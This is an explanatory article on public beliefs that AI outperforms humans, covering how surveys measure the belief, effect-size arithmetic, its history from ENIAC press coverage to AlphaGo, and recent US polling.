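# Belief that AI is superior to humans in intelligence, performance and speed, and its effect on public attitudes

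## What does it mean to think AI is superior to people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work for which people ordinarily need intelligence. It includes the statistical models banks use to score loan applications, as well as generative AI systems, such as chatbots, which produce text, images or code on request. Many people believe that AI systems are smarter than humans, better at particular tasks or faster at making decisions. Psychologists, pollsters and computer scientists study these beliefs because they may affect whether people accept AI, use it, follow its advice or oppose it.

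"Perceived superiority" means a person's belief that AI does better than humans in a specified respect. The belief can be false, since people can overestimate a poor system or underestimate a good one. If people who hold the belief also tend to view AI favourably, the belief did not necessarily come first, because people who already like AI may come to think well of its abilities.

### Intelligence, performance and speed

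Suppose a baker applies for a bank loan, and the bank can give the application to either a loan officer or an AI model. The baker may feel sure that the model is faster, because it answers in seconds and the officer takes a week. She may still think that an officer who has visited the shop would judge better whether she will repay. And she may find it absurd to call the model more intelligent than the officer, since it can only score loans.

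Her accountant might believe only that the model performs better. He expects it to predict defaults more accurately than any loan officer because it has the records of thousands of past loans. But he thinks it is no more intelligent than a spreadsheet, and he knows the bank will take a week to act on its answer. A neighbour who thinks modern AI is more intelligent than anyone at the bank could still expect it to do this job badly, because it lacks the officer's knowledge of the town.

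The beliefs that AI is faster, performs better and is more intelligent than people each need different evidence. Speed can be tested by timing both on the same task. Testing performance requires a record of outcomes and some agreement about which outcomes are good, such as few loan defaults or few creditworthy applicants refused. Intelligence has no agreed measure, which may be why people can argue about it for so long.

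Beliefs about AI's performance also vary widely from task to task. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), Schepman and Rodway asked 99 British adults, nearly all of them in work, how capable AI was compared to humans at 42 tasks taken from newspaper stories. AI was rated more capable than humans by 87 participants at helping to detect life on other planets, but by only 2 at psychological counselling. The answers date from May 2019, well before today's chatbots, so they are weak evidence of current opinion, but they show that a general question about "AI" can miss large differences between tasks.

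### Which human?

"Better than humans" is also incomplete until someone says which humans. The baker could judge the same model differently depending on whether she compares it with herself, an average person or an officer with twenty years' experience.

Whether AI is superior to people can depend on which people it is compared with. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 272 American participants looked at facts about a stranger, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000. The AI got 32 of the 40 cases right, or 80%, while participants who worked without it averaged 78% after ten practice rounds. But individual scores varied by about nine points around the group averages, which implies that a sizeable minority of people working alone beat the AI. Someone in that minority could correctly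 believe that the AI outperforms the average person but not her.

Behzad and colleagues asked whether the average person could do better than the AI, but many questionnaires use only the word "humans", so respondents must decide whom to imagine. Two people who agree about everything the AI can do may then give opposite answers because they have different humans in mind. Survey writers can avoid this by specifying whom they mean, as the polling company YouGov does when it asks people to compare AI with different people.

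### Trust, reliance and resistance

Thinking highly of a system is different from depending on it, but researchers often blur the two. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that writers frequently use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

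Trust here means an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to do well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, name belief in a system's superiority as one possible cause of over-reliance. But a person can hold this belief without over-relying on the system, as when a loan officer thinks a model is better than she is but follows it only when it is right.

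People can also rely on AI even when they distrust it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations written by humans and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it heavily because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the evidence is mostly the students' own accounts of their habits. Still, the interviews show that researchers cannot measure reliance by measuring trust.

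Behzad and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often a participant's final answer matched the AI's, but some answers would match even if the participant never saw the AI's advice. If the AI is right in 80% of cases and an unaided person in 78%, and their errors are unrelated, they will match in about 67% of yes-or-no decisions (0.80 × 0.78 when both are right, plus 0.20 × 0.22 when both are wrong). Only agreement beyond that baseline suggests that the advice affected the person's answers. One way to detect this effect is to record the person's answer, show the advice and then ask again. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a procedure with more than one step.

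Resistance means refusing, avoiding or opposing AI, whether as a user or as a citizen. The distinction matters because, as Schepman and Rodway point out, companies and governments often adopt AI without consulting the people it affects. The baker may have no way to decline the bank's model, in which case she would resist by complaining or voting. People can resist AI even when they consider it highly capable. In the 2019 survey, 71 of the 99 participants rated AI more capable than humans at using facial recognition to fine jaywalkers, but only 37 felt comfortable with the idea.

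AI aversion is a preference for a human over an AI for the same task, and AI appreciation is the reverse. Older work uses the terms algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, sometimes in a narrower sense. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion as a tendency to resist algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgment. Under that definition, people who are averse to algorithms are making a mistake, or at least giving up better performance. The broader definition also includes preferences that may be justified, such as that of a borrower who wants a human loan officer because she expects to have to explain a gap in her income.

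### Asking people what they think

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) divides an attitude into what people think, what they feel and how they act, and warns that survey results depend heavily on question wording. Perceived superiority belongs to what people think. Researchers measure it in several ways, which do not all capture the same thing.

The simplest way to measure this belief is to ask people to compare AI with humans directly. Schepman and Rodway offered five answers for each task, from AI being "much less capable than humans" to "much more capable". But the answers don't show how capable people think either one is. Someone who thinks loan officers and loan models are both hopeless, but the model slightly less so, gives the same answer as someone who thinks both are good and the model slightly better.

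Researchers can ask participants to score a human and an algorithm separately, which shows how high each score is, and then subtract one from the other. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) takes this method from an earlier experiment with people and applies it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. It counts a higher trust score for the human as aversion. Every model tested gave the human the higher score, but the gap changed with the label. The models stated more trust in an "expert algorithm" than in a plain "algorithm", and less in an "LLM agent". These results don't measure public attitudes, but they illustrate how easily a label can change the gap. A gap in trust is also not the same as a gap in perceived ability, since a person may trust a human more because the human is kind.

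Sometimes people other than the participants rate how capable AI seems. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), tests whether people prefer AI where they see it as more capable than humans. It draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, but according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seems in each setting. The results can therefore show that preferences differ between kinds of task, but not that the individuals who believed most in AI's superiority were the ones who preferred it.

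### Reading the size of a preference

A gap of ten points means one thing on a 100-point scale and cannot occur on a five-point one. To compare studies, researchers divide the gap by the spread of the ratings, which gives Cohen's d:

d = (average rating of AI − average rating of the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here combines the spread of both sets of ratings. If AI averages 60, the human averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. A positive d means people prefer AI, and a negative d means they prefer the human. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for researchers, calls these values arbitrary. It gives the counterexample of an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of only 0.1.

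A more intuitive reading comes from picking one rating of AI and one rating of a human at random. The chance that the AI's rating is the higher one is

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The √2 appears because the difference between two random ratings varies more than either rating does. If each set has variance s², the difference has variance 2s², and so a standard deviation of s√2. Its average is d × s. Dividing the average by the standard deviation leaves d/√2.

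When d, the standardized difference between two groups' averages, is 0, a random member of one group has a 50% chance of outscoring a random member of the other. At a "medium" effect of 0.5, the chance rises to 63.8% for a member of the higher-scoring group. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a methods paper on telling liars from truth-tellers, reports the same figure and an overlap of about 80% between the two groups.

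The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports, in one version of the analysis, a d of 0.20 for tasks where AI seems capable and there is little need for personalization (treating a person according to their own circumstances). At that value, a random rating of AI is higher than a random rating of a human 56% of the time. Where AI seems less capable and there is again little need for personalization, d is −0.70 and the figure falls to 31%. Results from individual studies vary widely around these averages. For the capable-AI tasks, about 80% of new results should fall between d values of −0.26 and 0.66, which correspond to 43% and 68%.

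The 56% figure compares ratings across people, so it doesn't measure the share of people who prefer AI. Every participant could rate AI slightly above the human, and the figure could still be near 50%, because some people rate everything highly and others rate nothing highly. The formula also assumes that ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, but answers on a five-point scale cluster and tie. For such data, *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives a version that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It is the number of pairs in which AI is rated higher, divided by the number of pairs in which the two ratings differ.

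### An overlap inside a common attitude scale

Attitude scales combine responses to many statements into a score. Schepman and Rodway built the General Attitudes towards AI Scale from 32 statements, which people rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They dropped the statements that fitted poorly and kept 20, with 12 in a positive subscale and 8 in a negative one. The subscales should be scored separately, because a statistical check found no single dimension underlying all 20 statements. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports two scores, as intended. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* combines them into one total, so a nurse with strong hopes and strong fears can get the same score as one with no view. Schepman and Rodway (2026) kept the two subscales in a ten-statement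 version, presented in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*.

One of the 12 positive statements in the full scale is "Artificially intelligent systems can perform better than humans." In the 2019 sample, 62 of 99 people agreed with it, but only 23 would have entrusted their life savings to an AI investment system, which suggests that agreeing with the statement commits people to little. Agreeing also raises a person's score for positive attitudes. If a researcher then reports that belief in AI's superiority goes with positive attitudes on this scale, part of the correlation comes from counting the belief twice.

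If a researcher measured the belief with that statement, it would correlate with the subscale even if answers to it were unrelated to answers to the other eleven, because it is one of the subscale's twelve statements. Given how strongly the positive statements correlate with one another in the 2019 data, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.14. If the other eleven were also unrelated to one another, the correlation would be 1/√12, or 0.29.

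Removing the statement fixes the arithmetic problem but leaves some overlap in meaning. Another positive statement says that an AI would be better than an employee in many routine jobs, and another expresses a preference for dealing with AI over a human in routine transactions, which is AI appreciation. Two more express a wish to use AI, in daily life and at work, so a study that uses the positive subscale to predict who will adopt AI has a predictor that overlaps with its outcome.

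None of the statements in the negative subscale compares AI with people, although one says that AI makes many errors, so the subscale is a useful check. Schepman and Rodway scored it so that higher numbers mean a more favourable view. People who rated AI as more capable at data-heavy tasks scored higher on the positive subscale, with a correlation of 0.57, but the correlation with the negative subscale was only 0.24. For tasks that call for human judgment, the figures were 0.52 and 0.18. The overlap in content between the capability ratings and the positive subscale probably explains some of that difference. Thinking AI is capable may also really go with enthusiasm for it while doing little to calm people's fears. Data from 99 people who answered both sets of questions in one sitting cannot separate the two explanations.

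## Where does the belief in superior machines come from?

The belief that machines outperform people is much older than the questionnaires that now measure it. American newspapers picked up the idea in February 1946, when reporters watched one of the first electronic computers run, and by 1963 a pollster was asking the public about it. Psychologists have since suggested that people also form this belief on their own, by applying rules of thumb about what machines are like.

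### Electronic brains

ENIAC was a 30-ton computer with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers at the Moore School in Philadelphia had built for the US Army. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes the press conference of 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. Burks then had it calculate the path of a shell that needed 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds to do this calculation, which took a person three days.

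Burks had demonstrated only fast arithmetic to the reporters, but many of them wrote about ENIAC as if it were a mind. The next day, the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers used "magic brain" or "mechanical Einstein". Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about ENIAC, sorted the words in their headlines, and found that they repeatedly presented the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

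The people who understood ENIAC objected at once. The War Department and John Mauchly, one of the machine's two inventors, cautioned that it did not replace creative thinking. When a high-school student wrote to Mauchly about doing algebra on a computer, Mauchly replied that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, and that a person had to decide beforehand which arithmetic. In Britain, the physicist D. R. Hartree wrote a sober description of ENIAC for the journal Nature. The Times of London then ran an article on it under the headline "An Electronic Brain", and Hartree wrote in to complain. The newspaper printed his letter, but British reporters kept calling computers brains.

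IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, holds the engineers partly responsible. Six women operated ENIAC, but the organizers kept them out of the reporters' view. According to the magazine, the engineers presented the machine as autonomous and intelligent, which advertised American technological power at the start of the Cold War and hid the human labour. A reporter who watched Burks push a button could not tell who had prepared the problem. Mauchly may well have been sincere when he corrected the newspapers, but he had also helped stage a demonstration that encouraged their mistake.

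Time magazine reported that experts disagreed vehemently about whether computers think, so reporters were not simply garbling a scientific consensus. One camp argued that a computer compares new figures with stored ones, much as a brain judges the present by past experience. The other replied that computers were mere tools. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a history of AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s, describes the thinking machine as a cultural myth that grew up alongside the research. By January 1957, Radio & Television News (1957) was calling "giant brains" a "much abused term" and crediting it to the writer Edmund Berkeley. The magazine also described the 1946 press conference as rather flat, with some reporters excited, others polite and a few bored.

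Martin thinks the headlines shaped what people believed about computers for decades. She had made a broader version of this argument in 1993, in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*. Her evidence is that surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found a significant number of people who still held the view of computers that newspapers had printed in 1946. But she has no survey from before ENIAC to compare with the later ones, and she did not link what particular people read to what they thought. She worked mainly from headlines in a collection of court documents, which she assumed was representative. She also points out that the photographs of small humans tending a huge machine looked like scenes from the 1927 film *Metropolis*, so some readers probably already had the idea before they saw the coverage.

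The brain metaphor impressed people but also frightened them. A Penn State article on the period describes a cartoon in which a boss orders an employee to stop thinking because "We've got an electronic brain for that". Yood, a researcher whose work the article presents, argues that the metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious, because it depicted a thinking machine faster and more efficient than they were. Manufacturers responded with a publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade the public that electronic brains would not destroy jobs.

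### What psychologists gave to the machine in 1951

While newspapers were describing machines as brains, the US Air Navigation Development Board wanted to know which parts of air-traffic control to leave to people. To answer, ten psychologists had to decide what machines were good for. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) gave their answer in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* as two lists, which engineers later called "Fitts's list".

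| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognizing patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
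| Judgment | |

The psychologists put speed first among the machine's advantages and had measurements to support this. A person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal, even in ideal conditions. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted far sooner. The psychologists also thought machines made fewer errors in routine work and did not get bored. They therefore recommended that machines monitor people for breaches of safety rules, although most engineers expected people to monitor machines.

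The list by Fitts and colleagues shows which part of the public's belief in superior machines had a sound basis, though it describes abilities and is not evidence of what the public believed. In 1951, the experts agreed that machines were faster than people and better at sums, but not that they had better judgment. The psychologists compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build. They wrote that nobody had managed to build a machine that reasons inductively, by drawing general principles from masses of data. Modern AI systems do a version of this when they learn from examples.

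The report also remarks in passing that machines solve mathematical and logical problems so fast that "the layman's imagination is overwhelmed". *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar which argues that computers cannot think, uses a comparison with film to show how that might happen. When still pictures are shown fast enough, viewers see movement, even if they know how the trick works. Similarly, the essay argues, a computer produces results so quickly that it seems to be thinking. This analogy is not experimental evidence, but it would explain why reporters who had watched a machine add numbers compared it with Einstein.

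### Lee's two factors

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed a national sample of about 3,000 American adults about "electronic brain machines", and in 1970 he published the results as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. Respondents heard a series of statements and said how much they agreed with each. Lee then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and found two groups.

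One group of statements treated the computer as a useful tool. People who agreed that computers would bring a better way of life also tended to agree that computers would free people for more interesting work. The other group treated the computer as an awesome thinking machine. It included the claims that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they "sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people". It also included the statement that these machines are strange and frightening.

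Lee found that the two factors were independent, so how useful someone thought computers were did not predict whether that person also thought of them as awesome thinking machines. People could hold both views, either one, or neither. Belief in a superior machine was therefore neither a form of enthusiasm for computers nor a form of opposition to them. A campaign that convinced people that computers were useful, like the one the manufacturers ran, might not have changed their awe or unease.

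Later researchers who reused Lee's statements found different groupings. When Morrison repeated the survey with Australian students in 1983, the factor that explained most of the variation in their answers was a set of worries that computers would take jobs, dehumanize people and gain power over their lives, rather than the view of the computer as a useful tool, as in Lee's survey. In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), Noble and O'Connor put 15 statements, many of them Lee's, to users of a new computer catalogue at the same university. From 271 usable sets of answers, they also found two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance.

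One of their statements, "These machines can make important decisions better than people," comes very close to perceived superiority. Its loading, which is roughly its correlation with a factor, was 0.325 for distrust and 0.318 for acceptance, so it did not belong clearly to either factor. People who agreed with it were somewhat more likely than others both to distrust computers and to welcome them. Agreement was rare, since on average the users rejected this statement more firmly than any of the other 14. Nearly all of them (95.6%) accepted the catalogue itself, whatever they thought of computers in general.

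Noble and O'Connor used varimax rotation, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so their study cannot confirm that distrust and acceptance are independent. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, used a method that lets factors correlate. He gave 121 students at the University of Illinois 100 statements about computers in ten areas of life. Statements about speed and accuracy still formed a separate factor, even though he had written them for areas as different as banking, elections and mathematics. One example was "I would have more trust in statistics processed by a computer than by hand." Statements about whether computers devalue people fell into a different factor. The students seem to have treated what a computer can do and what it does to human worth as different questions, although undergraduates taking part for course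 credit are a narrow group.

### AlphaGo and the forecasts of 2018

In January 1950 the British newspaper The Telegraph reported on a new computer under the headline "ACE MAY BE FASTEST BRAIN". *A Basic Lack of Understanding* (Cook, 2018) compares that article with press coverage of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Players had long thought that Go depended on the kind of judgment that Fitts and colleagues had assigned to people.

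South Koreans began to talk of an "AlphaGo shock". Maeng writes in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (2018) that people had long considered Go an "unconquerable sanctum of human supremacy", and that the defeat set off unprecedented interest in AI. For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about the match. The participants spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a human, and dreaded that it might one day threaten their existence. These reactions combined awe and fear, much as Lee's second factor had half a century before.

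Twenty-two interviews can show how people talked about the match, but not how many Koreans felt the same way. Measuring how far the country's attitudes moved would require asking a representative sample the same questions before and after the match. People who agree to be interviewed about a Go match may also have cared about it more than most.

Two years later, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked a larger sample of 2,000 Americans when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does each of them today. *High-level machine intelligence* reports the results as part of a study from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. The median respondent gave machines a 54% chance of reaching that level by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a slightly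 lower chance for 2028, at 50%.

AI researchers expected such machines much later. Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the method another team had used with experts in 2016. By that method, Americans in 2018 saw an even chance of such machines by 2026, and the experts saw one by 2061. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the experts were asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this matters much, and cite a 2017 pilot survey in which the public gave similarly early dates. But the pilot doesn't settle the question, because it asked about machines as capable as the average human, an easier standard. The gap also doesn't show that the public was wrong.

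Respondents as a group were confident that machines would surpass humans, but their support for developing such machines was lukewarm. Some 31% supported it and 27% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral or unsure. About a third (34%) expected the machines to do humanity more harm than good, including 12% who thought the outcome could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Only 5% expected it to be extremely good. People who expected a good outcome were much more likely to support development, with a correlation of 0.69.

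### Rules of thumb about machines

Psychologists use lay theories, people's informal ideas about how something works, to explain why someone would assume that an unfamiliar system, such as a booking website or a bank's loan model, is superior to humans. Newspapers and a famous Go match can explain why people have heard that machines are superior, but they explain this assumption less well.

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies communication and technology, calls one of these ideas the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that something done by a machine is accurate, unbiased and secure, without examining the machine. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested part of it in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), an experiment in which 160 people booked flights with the help of an online agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to an agent that appeared to be a machine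 than to one that appeared to be human. Those who already held the belief more strongly disclosed more to the machine than those who held it weakly, while the two groups treated the human agent alike.

That result suggests that a label can trigger a belief the person already holds. It does not show where the belief came from, and it concerns the security of personal data rather than intelligence. A customer could think a card number is safer with a machine than with a person because the machine has no use for the money, without thinking the machine is more intelligent.

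Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students searched images for a target and could use advice from either an automated aid or a human one. When asked, the students favoured the automated aid, but in practice they were more likely to neglect its advice than a human's. Dzindolet and colleagues explained the contradiction by supposing that the students held a "perfect automation schema". If people expect a machine to make almost no mistakes, its mistakes stand out, and they lose trust in it faster than they would in a person. The researchers inferred the schema from this pattern, so other explanations remain possible.

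The expectation was common well before those experiments. Creative Computing (1976), a hobbyist magazine, reported a survey that asked whether mistakes come from computers or from the people who program and operate them. The magazine treated it as fact that computers are "for the most part, error free", and about 68% of respondents gave the answers it considered correct. That description was fair for a machine that adds up a payroll. But a loan model can do its arithmetic perfectly and still be wrong about the baker, because the records of past loans don't determine what she will do. People who learned what to expect of computers from calculators may carry that expectation over to systems that make uncertain predictions.

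An early commentator on learning machines, quoted by History of Information, warned that an "aura of respectability" surrounds what a computer produces, so a person who adopts the machine's partial solution feels closer to the right answer than if he had used his own. Saving time adds to the temptation to accept the output as it stands.

Another lay theory is that AI is rational and humans are emotional. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, a 2026 article in Frontiers in Computer Science, deals with this view. Unlike the expectation of near-perfect automation, it does not imply that AI is better at everything. A baker applying for a loan might prefer a rational lender because a loan officer could be in a bad mood or dislike her accent. The same belief might lead her to trust a machine with her accounts but refuse to discuss her divorce with it.

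People's answers have followed that pattern for a long time. Wagman scored students' attitudes to computers in each area of life from 10 (least hostile) to 70 (most hostile). The students were most favourable towards computers in criminal justice (33) and in mathematics and statistics (34), and least favourable in counselling (52). Wagman suggests that habit played a part, since computers were first used in mathematics and had only recently reached counselling. That explanation was somewhat weaker by 2019, when counselling still came last in Schepman and Rodway's survey.

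The qualities that make a machine seem superior can also count against it. *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of why people reject algorithms, lists among the reasons a belief that they are inflexible and may be unfair, because they cannot take individual circumstances into account. A borrower who calls the bank's model consistent and one who calls it rigid may agree on how it works but disagree on whether loan decisions should be made that way.

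## How many people think AI is smarter or better than humans?

In July 2026, about a third of American adults thought AI was better at thinking than the average person. In May 2026, more than half of American chatbot users considered AI models smarter than themselves. Neither figure can represent public opinion in general, because polls differ in whom they survey, which humans they compare AI with, and whether they allow "not sure" as an answer.

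### Toddlers, professors and presidents

In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adult US citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same.

AI's lead of 4 points is too small to mean much. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points, but that applies to a single percentage. The margin on the gap between two answers is wider, because a sample that happens to contain too many people who say "better" will usually contain too few who say "worse". If the two shares are p₁ and p₂ and the sample size is n, the margin is

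1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

YouGov weights its answers to match the population, which reduces precision. A margin of 4 points implies that its 1,110 respondents give about the same precision as 600 people drawn at random. The margin on the gap is then about 6 points, so the true result could be anywhere from a 10-point lead for AI to a 2-point lead for the average person. This calculation does not account for any differences between people who sign up for YouGov's panel and everyone else.

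YouGov also asked the same question about other humans. The table gives the percentage who said AI thinks better minus the percentage who said it thinks worse.

| AI compared with | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
| Donald Trump | +33 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
| JD Vance | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | +23 |
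| Republicans | +15 |
| Democrats | +13 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average computer programmer | +2 |
| The average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

Many respondents were probably expressing their opinion of Biden and Trump rather than answering literally, since the literal answers would put both presidents below the average high school student. The results for the parties suggest the same. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI is smarter than Republicans than to say it is smarter than Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. Each group lowered its rating of the other party more than it raised its rating of its own, so AI ranked well ahead of both parties but roughly even with the average person.

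The toddler comparison helps show what people took the question to mean. If AI leads the toddler by 45 points, at most 72% or 73% of respondents can have said that AI thinks better, since the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. At least a quarter therefore did not say so. Some may have been unsure, but others may believe that a computer doesn't think at all, however well it answers questions. That would also help explain why AI's lead was only 3 points smaller over a professor than over the average person, since people who have already decided whether machines can think have no reason to change their answer when the human is better educated.

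YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with themselves, and more rated AI's thinking above their own than below it. Of the 14 individuals compared with AI, counting the respondent, Tyson was the only one whom more people rated above AI (27%) than below it (23%).

### From facts to therapy

Opinion was less evenly divided when YouGov asked in July about specific kinds of question instead of thinking in general. AI had a clear lead on questions that need factual knowledge, with 44% saying it is better than humans and 18% saying it is worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said AI is better and 28% said it is worse, which is again within the margin of error. More people favored humans on creativity, where 37% said AI is worse and 25% said it is better, also a clear lead. No view had a majority on any of the three.

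People rate AI lower when they compare it with professionals. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,122 adult citizens in August 2025 to compare AI with people who do a job for a living, both now and a decade from now. YouGov had asked the question about the next decade once before, in June 2023, when 2,000 citizens each judged a random 15 of 30 tasks, so about 1,000 people judged each task.

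| Task | AI is better now (2025) | AI will be better in a decade (2025) | AI will be better in a decade (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Predicting the weather | not asked | 48% | 46% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 43% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 34% | – |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | – |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 28% | – |
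| Driving cars | 16% | 23% | – |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 25% | – |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 16% | 16% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | not asked | 13% | 16% |

People compared AI with professionals in ten jobs as of 2025. AI had a clear lead only in translation, where 42% said it was better than professionals and 22% said it was worse. Opinion was almost evenly split on software, with 29% saying AI was better and 27% saying it was worse. In each of the other eight jobs, more people rated AI worse than better, including therapy, where 58% said it was worse and 11% said it was better.

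Forecasts for the five tasks with figures for both 2023 and 2025 shifted by no more than 3 points, although chatbots improved a great deal in that time. People may have already expected this progress in 2023, or they may have relied on a general idea, little changed by new products, of which work suits a machine. The second explanation fits the older surveys, in which counselling came last in both 1983 and 2019. In the 2023 poll, child care and elder care had the lowest figure (12%), while tech support (43%) and designing buildings (41%) were near the top.

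People can make these forecasts without having a high opinion of today's AI. Of the 57% who expected AI to overtake professional translators within a decade, at least a quarter did not think it had done so yet.

### Are chatbots smarter than the people who use them?

Elon University has twice asked chatbot users to compare AI with themselves. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports the first survey, which the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in January 2025 with 500 American adults who used large language models. Asked whether the models they used were smarter than they were, 49% said they were (26% "a lot smarter" and 23% "a little smarter"). Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as they were, 20% thought them less smart and 14% didn't know.

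Half of the same sample also said how likely they thought language models were to surpass human intelligence "in the most important ways" within ten years. About 53% of them thought it likely, only slightly more than the share who thought the models were already smarter than they were. A person can think a chatbot is smarter than they are without thinking it is, or ever will be, smarter than people in general.

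*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 30% of women and 20% of men called the models a lot smarter than themselves. If the sample contained about 250 of each, this gap is only just larger than chance would often produce. Graduates were more likely than other users to call the models a lot less smart than themselves. This is consistent with people judging their own intelligence as well as the models', though graduates may also ask harder questions.

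The centre ran its second survey from 14 to 18 May 2026, with 1,505 adults, of whom 1,163 used language models. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 56% of these users thought AI models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in 2025. A rise of 7 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce with samples of these sizes, but it could be due to a difference in question format. Without the people who answered "don't know", the 2025 figure would also be about 56%. For at least one question in 2026, about purpose in life, the published answers add up to 100% with no "don't know" among them. If the question about smartness also lacked that option, opinion may not have changed at all.

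Deferring to a chatbot on a particular point is also different from feeling outmatched by it in general. Rainie and Anderson report that 73% of users thought chatbots had better ideas than they did at least a small amount of the time, although the three answers they list add up to 69%. Just 8% said this happened much of the time.

Most users follow AI's advice at least sometimes, and most also check it. In all, 73% said that they follow its recommendations always, most of the time or sometimes, which could include people who usually ignore them. Two-thirds (66%) cross-checked answers against sources other than language models, 46% compared answers from several models, and 51% had given up on a particular chatbot because it performed badly. Since 56% thought the models were smarter than themselves and 66% cross-checked them, at least 22% must have thought the models smarter and still checked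 their answers. These figures are self-reported, however, and people may overstate how much they check sources.

The belief also did not make many users feel inadequate. When the centre asked how often they felt certain emotions about AI, 45% said they felt curious always or very often, and 32% said they felt smart. Only 9% felt threatened that often, 7% obsolete and 5% useless. So at least 49% of users thought AI was smarter than they were without often feeling obsolete. The 7% figure excludes users who felt obsolete only occasionally.

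Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on people in general. The centre asked all 1,505 adults to choose between two statements, and 64% chose the one in which AI replaces human beings in most tasks and undermines "our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% chose the one in which AI frees people from most routine tasks and lets them find greater purpose. Both statements assume that AI will be able to do most of the work, so neither matched the view of people who doubted that.

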